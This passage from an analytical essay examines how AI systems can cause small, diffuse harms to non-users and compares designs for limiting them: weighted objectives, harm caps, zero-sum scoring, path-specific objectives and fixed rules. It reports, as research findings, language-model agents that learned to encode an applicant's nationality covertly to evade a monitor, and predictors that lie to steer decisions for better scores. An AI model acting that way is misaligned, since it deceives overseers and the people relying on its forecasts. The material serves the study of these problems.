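OpenAI wrote the Model Spec and can change it. An outsider harmed by a violation can complain but has no right under the spec to an explanation or compensation. OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 version that its deployed models don't fully follow the spec yet. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) nevertheless calls the spec OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior.

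### Small, truthful and unwanted

Suppose a robotaxi company programs its cars to keep other drivers unsure whether they will yield. The cars obey traffic law and never signal anything false. Each encounter delays another driver by two seconds, and the fleet has 100,000 such encounters a day, so drivers lose about 56 hours a day in total, but no single driver loses enough to have a reason to complain.

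None of the rules above clearly applies. The EU's manipulation ban requires significant harm and an impaired decision. Its text mentions harm to a "group of persons", and *Recital 29*, which explains the ban, includes harm that accumulates over time. A regulator could therefore try to add up the two-second delays, but that would stretch a ban the Commission wants read narrowly. Agency law doesn't help the drivers because they have no contract with the company. The car also may not need any data that identifies them.

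The same gap allows other kinds of influence. A recommendation algorithm can show each viewer a true story when it is most likely to keep them watching. The buyer's agent can wait until the piano seller is tired, as long as it discloses that it is an AI and whom it works for.

Legislators left part of this gap on purpose. According to Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, don't in themselves count as harmful manipulation. This is reasonable, because a law against all unwanted influence would ban shop windows and haggling. But unlike a shop window, which shows everyone the same thing, an AI system can choose the moment and the message for each person, millions of times a day.

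Rights to complain, object or demand an explanation don't work well for such small losses, because using them takes far more time than the two seconds a driver lost. Someone would have to measure the total loss on the drivers' behalf. The Model Spec's request for minimal disruption to non-users comes closest to covering these losses because it applies however small the harm is, but only OpenAI can enforce it.

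## How could duties to third parties be built into a system?

Without waiting for a law, a robotaxi company can change what its cars optimize, or limit what they may do, so that they stop delaying other drivers by two seconds at a time. The table compares four designs a developer could use.

| Design | What it has to know | What it costs the principal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh other people's interests | What each affected person wants, and how much | Gains that cost others too much | The weight is too low, or the estimates are wrong |
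| Cap the harm | How much burden or loss of options it causes | Gains beyond the cap | The harm stays under the cap but falls on a few people |
| Remove the incentive to steer | How its influence on people affects its reward | Gains made through influence, even harmless influence | It still influences people as a side effect |
| Follow fixed rules of conduct | What it says, and what information it uses | Gains from lying or exploiting weaknesses | The harm breaks no rule |

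### Weighing other people's interests

The most direct design has the system maximize

principal's value + λ × (sum of everyone else's value)

The system is selfish when λ is 0 and counts everyone equally when λ is 1. The self-driving cars that accounted for the delays they caused used a version of this weighting, as did the assistant that maximized the unweighted sum of a user's and a bystander's empowerment.

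How much a given λ helps depends on the payoffs. In Game 1, the purchasing agent's best commitment was to haggle hard on two thirds of days. If it haggles on a fraction p of days, it earns 3 + p and the supplier earns 4(1 − p), so with a weight it maximizes

3 + p + 4λ(1 − p)

Once λ exceeds 1/4, this is largest at p = 0. The agent then always pays the fair price, which costs it 0.67 a day and gives the supplier another 2.67. In Game 2, no λ below 1 changes the agent's behavior, because everything it gains comes from the supplier. Likewise, an agent that values the piano seller's dollars even slightly less than its buyer's will still pay her as little as she will accept. A modest weight can prevent harm that is much larger than the principal's gain, but it doesn't prevent a simple transfer of money.

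The principal has a reason to set λ at zero, so someone else has to set at least a minimum. A developer can do this for all its customers at once, but a legislature has a better claim to speak for the people affected. Whoever sets the minimum also needs a common unit for measuring effects on the principal and on third parties. The routing cars compared minutes with minutes, but it is not obvious how many minutes of a passenger's time should count as much as a pedestrian's fright.

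Crowds make the choice harder. Suppose a delivery robot can save 60 seconds by taking a route that delays every pedestrian on it by 2 seconds, and λ, the weight on their delays, is 0.5. With 40 pedestrians, the delays count for 40 seconds and the robot takes the route. With 100 pedestrians, they count for 100 seconds and it doesn't. Both results seem reasonable, but by the same arithmetic 10,000 such delays outweigh more than two and a half hours of one person's time. The robot could use the average delay instead of the sum, but then it would take the route however many people it delayed, and a serious injury to one person in a large crowd would barely count.

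The system also needs a way to estimate what other people want. *Be Considerate* gives the agent a range of guesses about the goals of people who will act after it. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) has the agent assume that others have the same rewards it does. This requires no information about their goals, but it fails when their needs differ from the agent's. For example, a robot that doesn't use handrails would get no penalty for blocking one.

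Protecting third parties better therefore requires modeling them more closely. To spare the piano seller a bad deal, an agent would have to estimate whether she is tired or short of money, and it would need the same information to exploit her. If the company later lowered λ, the agent would start using those estimates against her.

### Capping the harm

A cap lets the system do whatever is best for its principal as long as the harm to others stays below a limit. In lending, the limit could apply to the social burden on people who would repay.

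In the earlier lending example, the two extremes were the naive cutoff of 0.5 and the most accurate cutoff of 0.7, and the burden at a cutoff τ was 5τ³/3. A cap of b therefore allows a cutoff of at most

τ = (3b/5)^(1/3)

Accuracy rises all the way from 0.5 to 0.7, so the lender will go as high as the cap allows.

| Cap on the burden | Cutoff | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.50 | 71.0% |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 73.2% |
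| 0.47 | 0.66 | 74.8% |
| 0.57 or more | 0.70 | 75.0% |

Lowering the cap from 0.57 to 0.47 cuts the burden on applicants by almost a fifth and reduces the lender's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Further cuts reduce accuracy more. The first cut loses so little accuracy for the burden it removes because the last small increases in the lender's cutoff help the lender very little and burden applicants the most.

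The gap between the extreme cutoffs depends on people's alternatives. In a simple model where applicants can raise their scores at a constant cost per unit, Hardt and colleagues show that the most accurate cutoff exceeds the naive one by the amount applicants are willing to raise their scores. If another lender offered applicants in the example a loan worth 60% as much, they would spend at most 0.4 instead of 1, and the most accurate cutoff would fall from 0.7 to 0.58. A cap therefore matters most when people have no alternative.

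A cap and a weight can produce the same cutoff, but they have different effects when the stakes change. If correct decisions become twice as valuable to the lender, it will raise its cutoff and impose a larger burden under a weight, but it can't do so under a cap.

The lender still has to estimate the burden, which depends on how people would respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a result by Jagadeesan and colleagues that, of a broad class of assumptions about applicants, the usual one of perfect rationality leads to the cutoffs with the highest social burden. With a more realistic, noisier model of people, the most accurate rule is less strict. A lender that assumes perfect rationality may therefore be imposing a burden that doesn't make its decisions more accurate.

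A cap on the average burden can also let some people bear much more than others. If making the same change is twice as burdensome for half the applicants as for the rest, a cap of 0.30 on the average allows a burden of 0.20 for one group and 0.40 for the other. Similarly, a cap on each harm can miss small harms that add up. A limit of three seconds per encounter would let the robotaxi company keep causing two-second delays, so the cap would have to apply to the fleet's total delay.

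The cap could limit how far an assistant may reduce bystanders' empowerment. This limit would not have disadvantaged the user in the hallway layout, because the assistant could have freed the user by stepping aside.

### Making it pointless to steer a decision

A designer can try to remove a system's incentive to steer people, rather than limit the harm from steering. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a traffic service that predicts jams less accurately on Route A than on Route B. If the service falsely forecasts a terrible jam on Route A, drivers will take Route B. Its accuracy record then improves because nobody is on Route A to prove the forecast wrong, and its forecasts for Route B are better.

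*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes to prevent this by making predictors compete. The numbers in its main example could describe a job center choosing between two training courses for a job seeker, who has a 50% chance of finding work after course A and a 25% chance after course B. The center wants the person to find work, and it scores its predictor by the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome.

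An honest predictor leads the center to choose A, and its expected score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If it falsely gives A a 20% chance, the center chooses B. The outcome of B is easier to predict, so the expected score rises to

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56

The predictor gains from the lie, and the job seeker's chance of finding work is cut in half.

Now suppose there are two predictors, and each one's score is its own logarithm minus the other's. For each course, the center believes whichever forecast is more favorable. If one predictor honestly says 50% for A, the other can't talk the center out of A by saying 20%. The center chooses A anyway, and the liar's expected score is

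(0.5 ln 0.2 + 0.5 ln 0.8) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.22

If both predictors say 20%, the center chooses B and both score zero. But either could then report the truth instead, get the center to choose A, and score 0.22 while lowering the other's score. If a predictor exaggerates the benefits of B, the center may choose B, and an honest rival will score better. Neither predictor gains by moving the center to a more predictable course, because that raises both logarithms equally and leaves their difference unchanged.

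Hudson proves that whenever both predictors know the true probabilities, they end up honest about the chosen action, and that action is the one the decision-maker would most prefer. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can guarantee this, so a developer is unlikely to choose one by accident.

In simulations with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, ordinary predictors learned to push decisions toward actions whose results they could predict. Their forecasts for the other actions became less accurate, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, the forecasts and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Predictors that had already learned to steer decisions also stopped doing so when they were retrained with zero-sum scoring.

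These were toy experiments, and real predictors usually have different information. The method also makes predictors honest with the decision-maker, which doesn't necessarily help anyone else. The job seeker benefits because the center wants them to find work, but a lender could use honest predictions to charge desperate borrowers more.

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) extends the approach to choosing which outcomes to tell a decision-maker about. One AI proposes a short list, and a second earns a reward if adding detail would change the decision. The first AI therefore has to include whatever matters to the decision-maker. In one application, language models picked a small set of tests that let a weaker model judge which of two programs was better. But a robotaxi company that doesn't care about other drivers would make the same decision whether or not it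 heard about their delays, so the list would leave those delays out.

### Scoring only the forecaster's mistakes

Joint scoring requires a separate forecast for each possible action. It is less suitable when people respond to the forecast itself, as drivers do. For these cases, Boeken and colleagues suggest changing what the score measures.

Squared error rewards a forecaster for making people more predictable as well as for being right. Boeken and colleagues estimate the forecaster's mistake alone. If n people receive the same forecast f, and the event happens to a share p̂ of them, the penalty is

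(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance variation from observing only n people. On average, the penalty equals the squared gap between the forecast and the probability that results from the forecast.

In the earlier example of positive feedback, the forecast of 80% led to a probability of 72.5%, so the new penalty would be 0.075², or about 0.006. An honest forecast of 70% would have a penalty of zero, so the forecaster would no longer have a reason to exaggerate.

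But the forecaster can still change what happens. In the negative-feedback example, the forecast that incurs no penalty is 62%, and publishing it lowers the event's probability from 70% to 62%. A correct forecast can also be harmful, as with the cancer center's retrained model, which would get a perfect score.

### Ignoring rewards that come through people

Some systems act on people directly instead of making forecasts. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent would earn a reward of 1 by going the long way and 10 by going the short way, but a person is standing in the short way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the reward of 10.

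A path-specific objective leaves out any reward that the agent gains by changing the person. If a is the agent's action, Z is the person's situation and U is the reward, the two objectives are

ordinary: maximize E[U(a, Z after action a)]

path-specific: maximize E[U(a, Z after a default action)]

Here the agent leaves the person alone by default. It calculates as if the person would still be in the way after a push, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. The designer doesn't have to work out how bad it is to push someone into a river.

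The designer has to decide which parts of the world to protect in this way, and to estimate how they would have developed under the default. Experiments generally can't measure this over several steps, so the estimate requires a simulation or strong assumptions. A simpler approach is to assume that people stay as they were at the start. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses a similar idea for a recommendation algorithm, rewarding it for the clicks it would be expected to get if users' opinions hadn't changed.

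Farquhar and colleagues tested a path-specific objective on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences. It didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, and it added less than 15% to the training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender caused more because it kept showing users the same topics.

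Removing a system's incentive to change people isn't enough, because it may still change them in the course of doing its job. Farquhar and colleagues call a situation stable if such side effects are unlikely to be bad, and they say that stability is hard to prove. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) adds that one variable can stand in for another. If a recommender has an incentive to change only a habit that closely tracks people's opinions, it may still make the same recommendations as one with an incentive to change the opinions themselves.

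The agent can also benefit from accidents. If it knocks the person into the river by mistake, it will then take the shorter route. The objective rules out harmless influence as well as harmful influence. For example, a car might back up at an intersection to invite another driver to go first, but a car with a path-specific objective would have no incentive to do this, because the benefit comes from the other driver's response.

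A later method, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), addresses influence that brings a reward only after several steps. It rewards each of an agent's actions for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent gets no reward for what happens later, so training doesn't teach it to set up later gains that the overseer wouldn't have approved. In one test, language-model agents reviewed simulated loan applications while a monitor looked for mentions of the applicant's nationality. Agents given ordinary training learned to pass the nationality along in a hidden form and use it in their decisions, but agents trained with MONA didn't.

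MONA doesn't prevent influence that works in a single step, such as flattery or one misleading sales message, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. It can also reduce performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

### Fixed rules of conduct

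A developer can also give a system rules that it must follow whatever the principal would gain by breaking them:

- Don't make false statements.
- Disclose that an AI is acting, and for whom.
- Don't use weaknesses that the system has inferred about someone.

None of these rules requires an estimate of anyone's welfare. To avoid telling a customer that a valid refund has expired, an agent needs to know that the refund is valid, but not how much the customer needs the money, so it can protect the customer without prying. The rules work the same way for one person or a million, and nobody has to choose a λ. Existing law already requires some of this disclosure, but a developer can apply the disclosure rule everywhere.

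The rule about weaknesses is the hardest to apply. A developer can forbid the agent to estimate whether the piano seller is tired, but if the agent has learned that offers succeed more often at 11 p.m., it would exploit her tiredness without estimating it. The developer would have to check whether the agent's timing depends on the person it is dealing with, and whether the agent could openly tell her the reason for that timing.

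It also matters whether a rule is written in the model's instructions or built into the software. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that an incentive stated in a model's instructions made essentially no difference in an inbox-sorting task, while incentives built into the structure of a bargaining task did change behavior. This finding concerns incentives rather than prohibitions, but it is a reason to test whether a written prohibition works before relying on it. Some rules can be part of the software, like the check that stopped agents from placing a group order until they had read their messages. A company could similarly block any refund refusal that contradicts its records.

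Fixed rules miss harm that involves no lie and no exploited weakness. They would allow the pushy car, the blocked hallway and the lender's high cutoff. An agent can also mislead people by carefully selecting true statements. A strict ban on false statements would rule out the fake victims that waste scammers' time. A developer who wants to allow them needs a narrow exception and a way to keep other users from claiming it.

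### Checks from outside

People outside a company need some way to tell whether these designs work. One way is to measure the company's performative power, which is the largest average change it can cause in people's behavior. The effect of any one action available to the company gives a lower bound, so an investigator doesn't need to find the largest change.

Sometimes the company's ordinary operations provide the experiment. Search engines rank advertisements by a score, so when two have nearly equal scores, which comes first is almost a matter of chance. Hardt and colleagues use a 2015 study of such near-ties, in which moving from second place to first added 0.0048 clicks per view to an average of about 0.023, an increase of about 21%. To apply this to everyone at once, they assume that one person's clicks don't affect another's. Outsiders can also run experiments. To measure the effect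 of lowering a site in Google's results, researchers used a browser extension that rearranged what volunteers saw.

A system can have power over people without harming them, so an investigator still has to show that the change is bad for them. But this kind of measurement could reveal small effects that no individual would report. For example, a city could compare how often other drivers brake near robotaxis before and after a software update.

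Inspecting a company's models of people might not be enough, because a company can steer people without one. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) describes a method that deploys slightly different versions of a predictor, measures how people's responses change its error, and then adjusts the predictor in whichever direction reduces the error most. The method estimates the effect of people's responses separately from the rest of the calculation, so an auditor could ask to see that estimate, and a company that didn't want to steer people could leave it out.

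People affected by a system can also act as a check on it if they can contest its decisions. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, so a successful challenge can reveal mistakes that the lender's own data can't. The process has to be open to people who aren't customers, such as someone whose account at another bank was frozen, and it needs a record of what the system predicted and did. Opting out helps less, because drivers can't opt out of meeting robotaxis, and a woman who withdraws her own data is still exposed by her sister's.

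### Acting together through data

People whose data trains a system can sometimes change its behavior themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a strategy in which members of a group add the same unusual signal to their data, such as a hidden watermark in their videos, and pair it with the outcome they want. A model trained on this data learns to connect the two. If the group makes up a share α of the training data, and the signal appears in a share ξ of everyone else's, the strategy works with a probability of at least

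1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

A small group can succeed if its signal is rare enough in the rest of the data. If the group makes up 1% of the data and its signal appears in one in 1,000 other cases, it succeeds at least 90% of the time. If the signal appears in one in 100 other cases, the guaranteed success rate falls to 1%. The formula assumes that the firm fits its data perfectly, though weaker versions hold without that assumption.

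How much members gain from a successful strategy depends on the platform's influence. If being promoted adds $100 a month to a seller's income, a strategy that works 90% of the time brings each member at least $90 a month on average. Researchers have studied similar tactics for raising ride-hailing prices and for reordering playlists so that little-known musicians get recommended.

These tactics require people to organize, and they help only those whose data the firm learns from, so they don't help a pedestrian, for example. A group's gains may also hurt sellers outside it, and fraudsters can plant signals too.

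### Does restraint put a firm at a disadvantage?

Some of these designs would require little sacrifice from a firm. A firm with low performative power can't gain much from steering people, so it gives up little by promising not to. Zero-sum scoring can even help the firm that uses it, because it gets more honest predictions. The self-driving cars that gave modest weight to others' delays also had shorter trips themselves.

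Powerful firms may have much more to lose by adopting these duties, so voluntary adoption is likely to be most common among less powerful firms, where it matters least. Honesty can also be a disadvantage, as Anthropic found when its more honest model was worse at negotiating.

Whether restraint puts a company at a competitive disadvantage depends on whether the people it affects can choose between companies. Loan applicants can go to the lender with the lower cutoff, so a lender that caps the burden it puts on applicants may gain customers, though some of them will be more likely to default. Drivers who share the road with robotaxis can't reward the company whose cars let them through, and that company's passengers get slower rides and may switch to a rival whose cars yield less. A limit that applied to every robotaxi company would remove this disadvantage, because no rival could sell faster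 rides by delaying other drivers more.
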